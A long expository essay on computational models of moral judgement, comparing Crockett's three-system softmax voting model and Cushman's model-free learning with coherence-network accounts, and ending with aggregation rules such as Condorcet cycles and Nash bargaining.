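A model-based search can quickly become unmanageable, because with ten actions available at each step there are a million plans six steps long. A model-free system only has to look up a few numbers, but those numbers can be out of date. In some conditions, rats that have learned to press a lever for food keep pressing it after they have eaten all they want. In other conditions they stop, which suggests that rats have both kinds of system.

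### The Pavlovian system

Crockett's third system, the Pavlovian one, prompts people to approach when they predict something good and to withdraw or do nothing when they predict something bad. People can learn which things predict harm, but their response to the prediction is fixed. Experience can retrain a model-free system to favour almost any action, whereas a Pavlovian system keeps discouraging action when a person predicts harm, even if acting would be better. Crockett thinks this is a reasonable default, since holding back is usually wise when some of the available actions might end badly.

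Physical violence may trigger an especially strong response, because it brings to mind screams, gore and a frightened face. Crockett allows that the Pavlovian system could get its prediction of harm either from the model-based system's picture of the outcome or from the model-free value of the act. The three systems are therefore not fully separate, and an error in one could spread to another.

### Adding up the values

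Crockett's rule for combining the systems comes from computational studies of decision-making. It adds the three values for each act and then uses a softmax function to turn the totals into probabilities. For a choice between pushing and refraining:

*P*(push) = exp(*βV*(push)) ÷ [exp(*βV*(push)) + exp(*βV*(refrain))]

*V* is an act's total value, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The parameter *β* controls how closely choices follow the totals. If refraining has a value of 0, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*βV*(push))].

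The following numbers are invented, with *β* set at 1 and refraining at 0:

| Act | Model-based | Model-free | Pavlovian | Total | Probability of favouring the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | +4 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Opening the trapdoor | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0.88 |

For the push, the probability is 1 ÷ [1 + exp(0.5)], or about 0.38. For the trapdoor, it is 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−2)], or about 0.88. The model-based value is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the other two systems.

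Crockett compares the systems to experts who each vote for an action, with stronger votes counting for more. In the trapdoor case, two of the three systems vote against the act, so a simple majority would reject it. Under Crockett's rule, the one vote in favour is strong enough to outweigh the other two.

The probabilities also depend on *β*. Raising it from 1 to 4 would lower the probability of favouring the push to 0.12 and raise the probability of favouring the trapdoor to almost 1. If *β* were 0, both would be 0.5 whatever the values. At any moderate *β*, someone whose values stay fixed will still give different answers on different occasions.

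The same arithmetic can represent some of the findings on brain damage and drugs. Crockett suggests that the medial prefrontal cortex helps to combine model-free values with model-based ones. If damage there removed the model-free value of −3 and changed nothing else, the probability of favouring the push would rise from 0.38 to 0.92, which fits the unusually utilitarian answers of patients with prefrontal damage. Earlier research links serotonin to Pavlovian predictions of harm. If citalopram, a drug that acts on serotonin, doubled the Pavlovian value to −3, the probability would fall from 0.38 to 0.12. Crockett also cites evidence that stress shifts control from model-based to model-free systems, and a 2012 study in which stress made deontological judgements more common.

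Results like these are easy to fit after the fact, though. The probability depends only on the total, so verdicts alone still cannot show how many systems contributed.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes experiments in which people could earn money by allowing electric shocks to be given to themselves or to a stranger. The model that best fitted their choices gave each person one exchange rate between money and their own pain and another between money and the stranger's pain, then used the softmax function to turn the resulting value into the probability of a choice. On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. The results support softmax as a description of how values become choices, but not the idea of several systems voting, because the model calculated the value of each harmful choice from a single trade-off between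 money and pain.

### Why killing as a means might seem worse

Crockett's framework could also explain why people find the trapdoor case, where the man's death is a means, worse than the switch case, where it is a side effect.

A model-based system can represent an act as a decision tree, with branches for the events that would follow. Crockett treats searching the tree as a series of internal actions, which the Pavlovian system can suppress just as it suppresses outward ones. The search stops or weakens when it reaches something terrible. Crockett calls this pruning, and cites a 2012 study by Huys and colleagues as evidence that it is a reflex, because it persists even when it keeps people from reaching rewards beyond the bad outcome.

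In the switch case, the rescue and the death lie on different branches. Diverting the trolley saves the five and separately kills the man on the side track, so the mind can prune the branch with the death and keep the one with the rescue. In the trapdoor case, both lie on a single branch. The man dies as his body stops the trolley, which saves the five, so pruning at his death also removes the rescue.

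Suppose, again with invented numbers, that saving five people is worth +5 and the death −1. A full search gives +4 in both cases. If pruning halves the weight of the first bad outcome and everything after it on that branch, the switch case is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the trapdoor case is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. If pruning removes that weight entirely, the values are 5 and 0.

This account is attractive because it needs no moral principle about using people. It also fits the lower approval that Awad and colleagues found when the side track looped back, so that the one person's body stopped the trolley. But it implies that people underrate deaths as side effects. If pruning halved the weight of those deaths, diverting a trolley from five people towards nine would still look worthwhile (5 − 4.5 = +0.5). That prediction seems wrong, so either pruning is much weaker than this or something else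 corrects for it. Crockett does not specify how strong pruning is.

Cushman also explained the difference in terms of subgoals. Using the man to stop the trolley requires the subgoal "harm a person", which people learn from experience ends badly, while diverting a trolley does not require that subgoal. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that someone who diverts the trolley also knowingly harms a person, so Cushman needs to show that intended harm has led to worse results for people than harm they foresee but do not intend. Ayars doubts that it has. A child who grabs a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that the other things will fall and break, usually gets into trouble despite not wanting to break them.

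Cushman could reply that model-free learning attaches values only to goals and ignores foreseen side effects. A 2015 study by Cushman and Morris showed that people can form habits of choosing goals, but Ayars points out that its participants both intended and foresaw the relevant outcomes, so the experiment could not separate intention from foresight. Crockett's account avoids this objection because it relies on where the harm falls in the decision tree, not on a history of punishment.

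### Disliking the act and disliking the outcome

If people attach value to actions themselves, they should dislike performing a typically violent act even when they know it is harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 people. One group performed five pretend acts of violence on an actor or a doll. They used a hammer to hit a plastic pipe under the actor's trouser leg, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The experimenter emphasised that nobody would be harmed.

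The researchers measured the resistance to blood flow in the participants' vessels, which rises when the vessels constrict under stress. Before the first act, as participants thought about what was going to happen, it rose by an average of 75 units in those who would perform the violent acts, 34 in those who would watch and 29 in those who would make the harmless movements.

Imagining a victim's pain should upset a person who watches about as much as one who acts, so the result suggests an aversion to performing the act. But that aversion could come from a stored model-free value, a Pavlovian response, or embarrassment at pretending to murder someone who is present. Faulty equipment, mistakes and implausible readings also removed 33 people from the physiological analysis. Among the 71 people with usable data on both measures, those whose blood vessels constricted more tended to be less willing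 to endorse harming one person to save several, with a correlation of −0.32.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tested whether such aversions predict moral judgements. They asked people how much it would upset them to perform harmless versions of violent acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, or to witness suffering, such as someone stepping on broken glass. In the first experiment, 330 people answered these questions and then rated sacrifices in six dilemmas. Aversion to acts and aversion to outcomes predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34.

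The researchers worried that answering one set of questions had influenced answers to the other, so they sent the aversion questions to people who had judged similar dilemmas two or three years earlier. Among the 93 who gave usable answers, aversion to acts still predicted judgements, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation for aversion to outcomes was only 0.18, and it almost disappeared after the researchers controlled for aversion to acts. In a third experiment, separate groups of 73 people answered questions about acts or about outcomes, and the correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for outcomes.

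People also take suffering into account. In the second experiment, a standard measure of concern for others also predicted condemnation, although participants had completed it along with the original dilemmas. In a fifth experiment, Miller and colleagues varied how unpleasant acts were to perform and how much suffering they would cause, and both had large, independent effects on judgements. Ayars also questions whether the correlations show that aversion to an act causes people to condemn it. People who firmly accept the rule "do not kill" may condemn the sacrifice because of the rule, and may dislike stage stabbings because these resemble breaking it.

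### Watching people learn

None of these experiments observed anyone learning. Researchers usually do that with a two-step task, in which a participant chooses between two pictures. The left picture usually leads to a blue screen and the right one to a yellow screen, but about three times in ten each leads to the other screen. Suppose the participant picks the left picture, lands unexpectedly on yellow, and someone receives a shock. A model-free system would lower the value of choosing left, because that choice came before the shock. A model-based system would attribute the shock to the yellow screen and choose left again, since left is the best way to avoid yellow. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each kind of learning affects a person's choices.

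Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used such a task with real shocks and analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. Participants used both kinds of learning, with an average weight on model-based learning of 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting a stranger. After a shock to the stranger, they were more likely to switch pictures, whether or not the picture they had chosen normally led to the screen where the shock happened. Participants who relied more on model-free learning for the stranger also tended to object more strongly to harming innocent people as a means of helping others, with a correlation of 0.37.

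Cushman and Crockett would expect that correlation, but not another of the results. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that varied in how unpleasant they would be to perform and how much suffering they would cause. Several measures of model-free learning for the stranger correlated with sensitivity to suffering, but none correlated reliably with sensitivity to how unpleasant the act would be to perform. Lockwood and colleagues note that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which may explain the link. If so, it is less clear that a model-free system produces judgements that ignore consequences.

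It is also unclear whether avoiding harm is special. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults earned rewards for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. They relied less on model-based learning when playing for the stranger, and the gap was smaller in people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. This suggests that people sometimes avoid the effort of planning for someone else. Effort is a less convincing explanation of Lockwood and colleagues' result, because their participants treated the stranger differently only after a shock and responded just as quickly for the stranger as for themselves.

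Tahmasebi and colleagues replaced the pictures in these tasks, which had no moral meaning, with a dilemma that 130 people faced 125 times. A runaway wagon carries explosives and dangerous pathogens. Sending it left obeys a track closure sign and spares a colleague, but may contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. Sending it right breaks the rule and may kill the colleague. Three times in ten, a faulty computer sends the wagon the way the person didn't choose.

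When the computer had worked properly, participants repeated their previous choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had failed, they did so 88.6% and 88.7% of the time. This combination indicates that participants used both kinds of learning, with an average weight of 45% on model-based learning. But the effects were small, and most people usually chose the same track again whatever happened.

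The study also complicates the pairing of model-free learning with deontological judgement. Tahmasebi and colleagues propose that people learn whether to follow rules or weigh costs and benefits. A model-free system could then make someone more utilitarian if weighing costs and benefits had worked well in the past. The researchers acknowledge that participants might simply have learned about the two tracks instead. The pairing of model-based learning with utilitarian judgement has some support. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* cites *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2021), which includes a two-step task, as linking model-based learning to a preference for saving more lives.

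### Condemning what one has never done

Hardly anyone has pushed a man in front of a trolley, and most people have never seen anyone punished for it. If model-free values come from experience, it may seem puzzling that people have one for this act.

Part of the answer is that the model-free system can generalise from ordinary pushes. People also learn by watching others, and Crockett cites a study in which observing someone else's results engaged similar brain structures to learning from one's own. She also suggests that the model-based system trains the model-free one through imagined experience, as in a class of computer algorithms called Dyna. For example, a parent's warning could lead a child to imagine hurting someone and being punished, and the imagined punishment would change the act's stored value as a real one would.

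Ayars finds the evidence for model-free learning by observation tentative, and notes that the brain signals are weaker than those from direct experience. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute. If imagined punishments count, a defender can attribute almost any condemnation to a punishment that someone once imagined. Imagined good outcomes should also weaken condemnation, and it would be worth testing whether a person who repeatedly pictured the five workers going home to their families would gradually come to mind the push less.

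According to Ayars, people with different experiences of violence should also judge the footbridge case differently. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, but a study of 8,778 people found that men were only slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. Children as young as three condemn the push, and studies had found little variation between cultures.

The update rule partly answers this. In the example of the child, the value was already −3 after two pushes and could never fall below −4. Someone who had seen a hundred pushes would have nearly the same value as someone who had seen ten, if the pushes ended equally badly on average. The rule therefore predicts different judgements from people for whom pushing turned out differently, not simply from people who saw more of it. Boys who sometimes got what they wanted by pushing might even mind it less. Agreement about the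 footbridge case is also weaker than Ayars assumed, since about half of Awad and colleagues' participants chose the sacrifice. Still, nobody in this debate has directly compared the judgements of people who are well documented to have learned different things about pushing.

### From aversion to wrongness

Even if experience explains why people dislike an act, it may not explain why they think it wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee in his favourite café when an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. This is far worse than Sam expected, so a model-free system should sharply lower the value of going to cafés. He may never want to enter one again, but he won't think it wrong for others to do so. The people who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't think they were doing anything wrong either.

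This objection also applies to Crockett's rule, because softmax gives the probability of choosing an act, and people can refuse to do something without condemning it. A complete theory also needs to explain how people get from being unwilling to do something to judging that nobody should do it.

Ayars suggests that the missing step is recognising that an act breaks a moral rule. In the footbridge case, a rule against intentional harm and a learned aversion to pushing might together produce condemnation. This would explain why personal force made the act seem worse only when the harm was part of the plan. It would also reduce the appeal of Cushman's theory, which was meant to explain such judgements without supposing that people represent moral rules.

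May argued that people's sensitivity to consequences and personal harm shows that they reason from moral rules. In a reply, Haas (2019) defends the simpler view that general mechanisms for valuing things, which are not specific to morality, can explain the same evidence.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Cushman allows model-free values to attach to abstract descriptions of acts. He needs this to explain why people condemn poisoning, even though putting something in a drink has usually had no bad results in their experience. A strong negative value for "harm a person" would behave much like a rule against harming people. Rules and model-free values differ most clearly in how quickly they can change. A visitor who learns that a community forbids picking a certain flower can immediately judge that picking it there would break a rule, whereas the model-free update normally changes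 a value over repeated experiences. Defenders of the model-free view could say that instruction works through imagined punishments, but if hearing a single sentence is enough to complete the training, it is hard to deny that the visitor has learned the rule.

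## How could a network of moral beliefs settle on a verdict?

On the voting picture, influence runs only from the systems' values to the verdict. On a rival picture, the emerging verdict can also change the beliefs and values that led to it. Someone who starts to lean against pushing the man may begin to doubt that his body would stop the trolley, or that saving the most lives matters as much as they had thought. Principles, factual beliefs, feelings and the verdict constrain one another until they settle into a stable pattern, and the person's judgement is part of that pattern.

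John Rawls gave an informal version of this idea in 1971. He argued that people can justify moral principles by adjusting both the principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. He gave no exact measure of fit. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) proposed one in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* and applied it to perception, scientific explanation, law and ethics.

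### The coherence problem

A coherence problem starts with a finite set of elements, which may be principles, factual beliefs, goals or possible actions. Weighted constraints connect some pairs of elements.

A positive constraint connects two elements that fit together, such as a principle and an act it supports. Accepting both elements satisfies it, and so does rejecting both. A negative constraint connects two elements that conflict, and the only way to satisfy it is to accept one and reject the other. A solution sorts every element into an accepted set or a rejected set, and its score is:

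*W* = sum of the weights of all the satisfied constraints

The task is to find the solution with the highest *W*. Even the best solution may leave some constraints unsatisfied, because there may be no way to satisfy them all.

As it stands, the definition would give a person the same *W* if they rejected everything they now accept and accepted everything they now reject. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in *Chapter 6* of an online textbook that someone who made this switch would believe that the moon is made of cheese and be just as coherent as before. Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid this problem by favouring some elements, such as reports of observations in science. Accepting a favoured element adds to *W*, but a person may still reject it if doing so satisfies enough other constraints.

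In ethics it is less clear which elements deserve this credit, since nobody observes that killing is wrong the way they observe a thermometer reading. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that the link between coherence and truth is harder to defend here. A psychologist can set that worry aside and give credit to whatever a person finds plausible in its own right.

### The footbridge case with four elements

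A small network can represent the footbridge case. The elements are:

- *K*: do not kill
- *S*: save the most lives
- *P*: push the man
- *N*: refrain from pushing

The following weights are invented. *K* supports *N* with a weight of 2, and *S* supports *P* with a weight of *x*. *P* and *N* exclude each other, so a negative constraint of weight 4 connects them. Accepting *K* earns a credit of 3, and accepting *S* earns 2.5. *x* might rise if the push would save fifty people instead of five, or if the person became more confident that it would work.

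There are 16 ways to accept or reject four elements. These four score highest at both of the values of *x* shown:

| Accepted | Rejected | *W* | *W* at *x* = 1 | *W* at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K*, *S*, *N* | *P* | 2 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| *K*, *S*, *P* | *N* | *x* + 4 + 3 + 2.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| *K*, *N* | *S*, *P* | 2 + *x* + 4 + 3 | 10 | 12 |
| *S*, *P* | *K*, *N* | 2 + *x* + 4 + 2.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

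In the best pattern at *x* = 1, both principles are accepted and the verdict is not to push. At *x* = 3, both principles are still accepted, but the verdict is to push. The two patterns tie at *x* = 2, where the verdict changes.

Whichever verdict they reach, the person still believes a principle that they do not follow. At *x* = 1 they let five people die although they accept that they should save the most lives, and at *x* = 3 they favour killing the man although they accept that they should not kill. This may partly explain why a hard case can still trouble someone after they have decided.

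The result also depends on how firmly the person holds each principle. Suppose accepting *S* earned a credit of only 1. At *x* = 3, the best pattern would then accept *K* and *N* and reject both *S* and *P*, for a *W* of 12. Raising *x* further would never produce a verdict in favour of pushing, because rejecting both *S* and *P* satisfies the constraint between them just as well as accepting both. Philosophers use counterexamples in much this way when they conclude that a principle may be wrong because it clearly requires something terrible.

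### How a network finds a pattern

A person can check every pattern by hand when there are four elements, but 100 elements have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ patterns. The general problem is also NP-hard, so if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient method solves every case. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore look for good approximations.

Their preferred method is connectionist, meaning that it uses a network of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become excitatory links, through which an active unit raises the activation of its neighbour, and negative constraints become inhibitory links, through which it lowers it. All the units start at about 0.01. In each cycle, every unit *j* receives a net input from the units connected to it:

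net(*j*) = sum over connected units *i* of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *a*(*i*)

Here *w* is the weight of a link and *a* is an activation. All the units then update at once:

- if net(*j*) is positive, new *a*(*j*) = 0.95 × *a*(*j*) + net(*j*) × [1 − *a*(*j*)]
- otherwise, new *a*(*j*) = 0.95 × *a*(*j*) + net(*j*) × [*a*(*j*) + 1]

The factor 0.95 makes activation fade by 5% per cycle unless the input sustains it. The bracketed terms make each change smaller as the unit approaches its limit. When the activations stop changing, the elements with positive activation count as accepted.

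To run this on the footbridge example at *x* = 1, we can divide all the weights by ten to keep the steps small, and supply the credit for *K* and *S* through links from an extra unit fixed at 1. Activation spreads first to the principles and then to the acts. Pushing and refraining both have some activation for the first few cycles, before the inhibitory link between them takes effect. The activation of *P* starts to fall in the fourth cycle and becomes negative in the sixth. The network settles with *K* and *N* at about 0.91, *S* at 0.77 and *P* at −0.85, which matches the best pattern in the table. Without its link to *P*, *S* would have settled at 0.83. The person still accepts that they should save the most lives, but a little less strongly because they have decided not to push.

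The method can also settle on a pattern that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. This is easy to see in a simpler method that Thagard and Verbeurgt describe, which switches one element at a time whenever this raises *W*. Suppose someone using it has settled on *K*, *S* and *N* at *x* = 1 and then learns something that raises *x* to 3. The best pattern now includes pushing, but reaching it requires switching *P* and *N* together. Rejecting *S* alone raises *W* from 11.5 to 12, and after that no single switch raises it further. They therefore keep their verdict and abandon a principle that the best pattern would have kept.

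The pattern they reach has 96% of the highest possible coherence, yet it gives the opposite verdict. Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that, in general, a nearly optimal pattern can differ from the best one in almost any way. One of Thagard and Verbeurgt's methods always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum *W*, and the connectionist method did equally well in their tests, but these results offer only limited reassurance about the verdict.

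### Deontological coherence

The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell applied this approach to everyday moral judgement in 2016, in a framework they called deontological coherence. They think people reason about morality mainly in terms of rights and duties, much as lawyers do, and settle conflicts between duties by finding a coherent pattern that also includes their factual beliefs, attitudes and emotions. Despite its name, the framework allows for judgements that are not characteristically deontological, because a duty to rescue five people can outweigh a duty not to harm one.

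The framework makes three predictions about how people revise their beliefs. First, they should change their beliefs and values to support the verdict they are moving towards, which psychologists call a coherence shift. Second, most of this change should come before they commit to the verdict, so it cannot simply be a way to justify a choice they have already made. Third, any task that makes people attend to and understand the issue should start the process, even if nobody asks them for a decision. Holyoak and Powell also expected people on both sides of a question that sharply divides opinion to be confident.

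Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, tested these ideas with a dilemma about climate justice. Participants imagined leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it. They disagreed about facts, such as how many jobs it would create, and about values, such as whether the environment or human welfare should come first. Participants rated their agreement with 14 of the advisers' claims before and after reading the arguments. Dummy statements in the first round of ratings helped hide the connection between the claims.

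Of the 251 people from the UK in the first study, 132 rejected the mine and 118 approved it. Between the first ratings and the second, the two groups' beliefs moved further apart, each towards its own verdict. People adjusted their beliefs but did not replace them, since participants' average support for the mine across the claims correlated at 0.74 between the two rounds. Participants whose initial beliefs fitted together poorly found the decision harder. *Causal coherence*, which appears to report the same two studies more fully, adds that the statistical associations between different beliefs grew stronger as people formed a judgement.

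The second study divided 600 students into four equal groups. One group repeated the first study. Another rated the claims a second time before being asked for a verdict, and its members' beliefs still moved towards the verdicts they later gave. A third read about the coal, the environment and people's welfare without any suggestion that these had to be traded off, and a fourth read a history of pasta. Neither of the last two groups polarised. This counts against the third prediction, because the students who read about the coal had to attend to and understand the same concerns. People seem to need to face a conflict before they revise their beliefs in this way.

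The evidence for the second prediction is weaker than it looks. A student who imagines being the leader responsible for approving a mine may well decide privately before being asked for a verdict. Ordinary persuasion could also produce the same results. If one adviser convinced some participants that the mine would create many jobs, those participants would both change that belief and approve the mine, without the verdict influencing the belief. And participants in both studies were on average only "somewhat" confident, whereas Holyoak and Powell expected strong confidence on both sides.

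A better test is to change people's moral view of an act without telling them anything new about its consequences, and check whether their factual beliefs change too. Liu and Ditto (2013) did this with capital punishment in *What Dilemma?*. People who read an essay about whether it was right or wrong in itself changed their beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks, although the essays gave no information about either. They also found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do, both in trolley-style cases and in real controversies.

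The people in Greene and colleagues' study who expected Joe's plan to turn out badly may therefore have doubted it partly because they already found it unacceptable.

### When a case changes a principle

People can also revise the principles themselves. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) used the transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this would be wrong, but most also agree strongly that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives.

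In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories, and for some of them the last was the transplant case. They then used an unnumbered slider to rate their agreement with several statements, including the principle about saving the most lives. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 six hours later. In a second experiment, people gave ratings only after a delay, to test whether they revised the principle without an immediate prompt, and the effect was similar.

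The lasting change suggests that people were not just trying to look consistent for a few minutes or reacting to the unpleasantness of the story, and nobody had asked them to reconsider anything. But we may not need a network of beliefs to explain the change. The statement contains the word "always", so a person who judges the transplant wrong has found an exception to it and has a logical reason to agree with it less. The coherence account makes a more distinctive prediction when there is no logical contradiction, as when an essay on whether executions are wrong in themselves changes what someone believes about deterrence.

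### Guarini's objections

Thagard wanted to use coherence to show how people ought to reach moral verdicts, as well as how they do. In a 1998 article on ethical coherence, he tried to do this by describing how people reason at their best. His main example was Paul Bernardo, a Canadian murderer whose crimes led some opponents of the death penalty to feel that he deserved to die. Thagard's network combined four kinds of coherence: between principles and judgements, between hypotheses and evidence, between actions and goals, and between similar cases. He hoped that once people had agreed on a set of constraints through discussion, coherence algorithms could bring them to a consensus.

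Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, doubts that they could, because agreement about past cases does not determine the weights. In the footbridge example, one person may have *x* at 0.5 and another at 1.5, and both will refuse to push. If a new case raises *x* by 1 for each of them, the first will still refuse but the second will push. Their earlier agreement neither reveals this difference nor shows whose weights are right. The same problem arises in deciding how much each of the four kinds of coherence should count. A strict follower of Kant may give no weight to empirical facts, while a utilitarian may give weight only to them.

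Bailey (2003), in *Commentary on Guarini*, replies that the problem of fitting weights to past cases is not special to ethics, since two networks that agree on every past scientific dispute can disagree about the next one. Bailey's more serious worry is that choosing weights is itself partly a moral decision, because it depends on how much someone already favours consequences over duties. In that case, people can use coherence to work out what follows from their moral commitments, but not to replace those commitments with something neutral.

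Guarini also objects that the results depend on how finely we divide principles. Suppose we add two rules to the footbridge example, one about saving the most lives near railways and one about saving the most lives on bridges. Both follow from *S*, so each has a strong positive constraint with it, say of weight 5. Each also supports pushing with a weight of 1. At *x* = 1, the three links to *P* have the same effect as a single link of weight 3, so the best pattern switches from refraining to pushing, even though nobody has offered a new reason to push.

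Bailey argues that this kind of objection is uncharitable, because Thagard compares different patterns over a fixed set of elements and need not claim that larger sets are more coherent. This fairly answers the charge that adding beliefs makes a person more coherent, but it doesn't explain why restating a principle should change the verdict. A defender could require rules derived from the same principle to share its weight. They would then need a way to tell a restated reason from a new one.

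Guarini considers his last objection the most important. When people reason well, they can argue for their conclusions. But nobody can argue for one large set of beliefs over another by citing its higher *W*, since nobody can calculate *W* for that many beliefs in their head. A computer could help, but Thagard was trying to describe good reasoning that people managed long before computers.

Bailey suggests that coherence might justify a person's beliefs even if the person could not show that they were coherent, just as someone can recognise a face without being able to explain how. Thagard could add that people share the work by arguing with one another, each drawing attention to a few constraints at a time. These replies seem adequate for explaining how people reach verdicts, because a network in the brain could settle without anyone knowing its score. They are less satisfying for persuading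 someone who disagrees, because a person who hears only that the other side's beliefs fit together better has no premise to examine.

### Comparing votes and networks

As long as people keep both principles, the coherence and voting pictures are hard to tell apart. In the four-element example, the choice between pushing and refraining then depends only on whether *x* is more than 2. The result is the same as if one system voted for the push with strength *x*, another voted against it with strength 2, and the stronger vote won. Blokpoel and van Rooij recommend checking whether two models are equivalent before treating them as rivals, and these two are very nearly equivalent for a single verdict of this kind.

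The two pictures differ over whether a verdict changes the person's other beliefs. Under Crockett's voting rule it does not, so someone who rejects the push should remain just as sure that it would have worked. The coherence picture predicts that they will start to doubt it. Liu and Ditto's results favour coherence, although the voting picture can partly explain them, since pruning could make people underrate the benefits of a terrible act. But pruning would not explain why people who approve of a coal mine come to expect more jobs from it.

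The voting and network models also differ in how one judgement affects later ones. In the voting models, a judgement about the transplant case should not change the value of pushing until the person has some new experience, real or imagined. In a network, if that judgement weakens the belief in saving the most lives, it should also weaken the case for pushing. Horne and colleagues measured agreement with the principle, not later verdicts, so their experiment only partly tests this.

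Other findings favour votes. The learning models explain where values come from, while the coherence models take their weights as given. If one part of the brain supplies a particular value, it is easier to explain why damage to that part makes people more willing to sacrifice someone. A network could represent the damage as a weaker link, but the definition of coherence doesn't specify which link. Białek and De Neys also found that people are less confident when saving more lives requires harming someone, which suggests that the conflict often continues after the verdict. Coherence models can allow for some lasting conflict, as in the example, where *S* stayed active after the network had settled on refraining.

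The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process. What people have learned about acts and outcomes could set the network's starting weights, and the network could then change their beliefs as they think. Horne and colleagues suggest that people actively consider only a few of their moral beliefs at a time, which is why contradictions between them can go unnoticed for years. If so, a verdict would also depend on which beliefs the question happened to bring to mind.

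## What changes when there are many systems instead of two?

When two systems favour opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the mind reaches the same verdict whether it adds up their votes or lets the stronger one decide. With three systems, the two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose one system opposes an act with strength 5 and two others favour it with strength 3 each. Adding the votes gives a verdict for the act, 6 to 5, but letting the strongest system decide gives a verdict against it.

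Many moral conflicts involve more than the number of lives saved and the manner of killing. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* lists studies in which how people traded loyalty against fairness predicted their attitudes to whistleblowing, and how they traded authority against fairness predicted their attitudes to social justice protests. Different values need not come from different systems, but if they do, the verdict may depend as much on the rule that combines the systems as on the systems themselves.

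### When every option loses to another

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a scarce medicine and three patients who need it. Alice is the doctor's friend and the most seriously ill, but she joined the queue last. Bill is a stranger who has waited longest, and he is the second most ill. Carl is the doctor's brother, who is the least ill and second in the queue. Three systems in the doctor's mind rank the patients, one by need, one by place in the queue and one by closeness to the doctor:

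| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Alice | Bill | Carl |
| Fairness | Bill | Carl | Alice |
| Loyalty | Carl | Alice | Bill |

If the systems settle each comparison by majority vote, Alice beats Bill because care and loyalty favour her. Bill beats Carl with the support of care and fairness, but Carl beats Alice with the support of fairness and loyalty, so every patient loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785, and it can arise in the same way among systems in one person's mind.

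The order of the comparisons then determines who gets the medicine, which always goes to the person left out of the first comparison. If the doctor first compares Alice with Bill and then compares the winner with Carl, Carl gets it. Starting with Bill and Carl leads to Alice, and starting with Carl and Alice leads to Bill. The doctor might find every comparison easy and never notice the problem, since each of the three rankings is consistent.

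The example shows only that a divided mind could behave like this. Researchers could test whether people do by giving them such comparisons in different orders and checking whether the option introduced last wins unusually often.

### Rules that use strength

A majority vote ignores how strongly each system favours a patient. Suppose the systems also give each patient a score out of 10, with these invented numbers:

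| | Alice | Bill | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Fairness | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 16 |

Adding the scores with equal weights selects Alice. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because each patient gets a single total. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the system with the strongest response determines the choice alone. Here that system is loyalty, so Carl gets the medicine. Under a veto rule, any system can exclude an option. If each system excludes patients it scores below 3, care excludes Carl, fairness excludes Alice, and Bill gets the medicine.

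The systems could also reach something like a bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that a fair bargain maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. Suppose the medicine will expire if the doctor cannot decide, and every system scores that outcome at 0. The products are 126 for Alice, 140 for Bill and 50 for Carl, so Bill again gets the medicine. Multiplying penalises uneven scores, so Alice's low score for fairness hurts her more here than in the sum.

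Nash's rule also avoids a serious problem with adding, which is that the winner can depend on the scale each system uses. If the loyalty system's numbers were doubled, Carl would have the highest total, with 26 to Alice's 25, but every product would also double, so Bill would still win under Nash's rule. Theories that add up values, including Crockett's softmax rule, need a reason to treat a point from one system as equal to a point from another. Bargaining theories instead need an account of what happens in a deadlock, and a system that loses little from deadlock can hold out for more. Minsky's suggestion that deadlocked processes lose control to something else, such as hunger, would give each of them a reason to settle.

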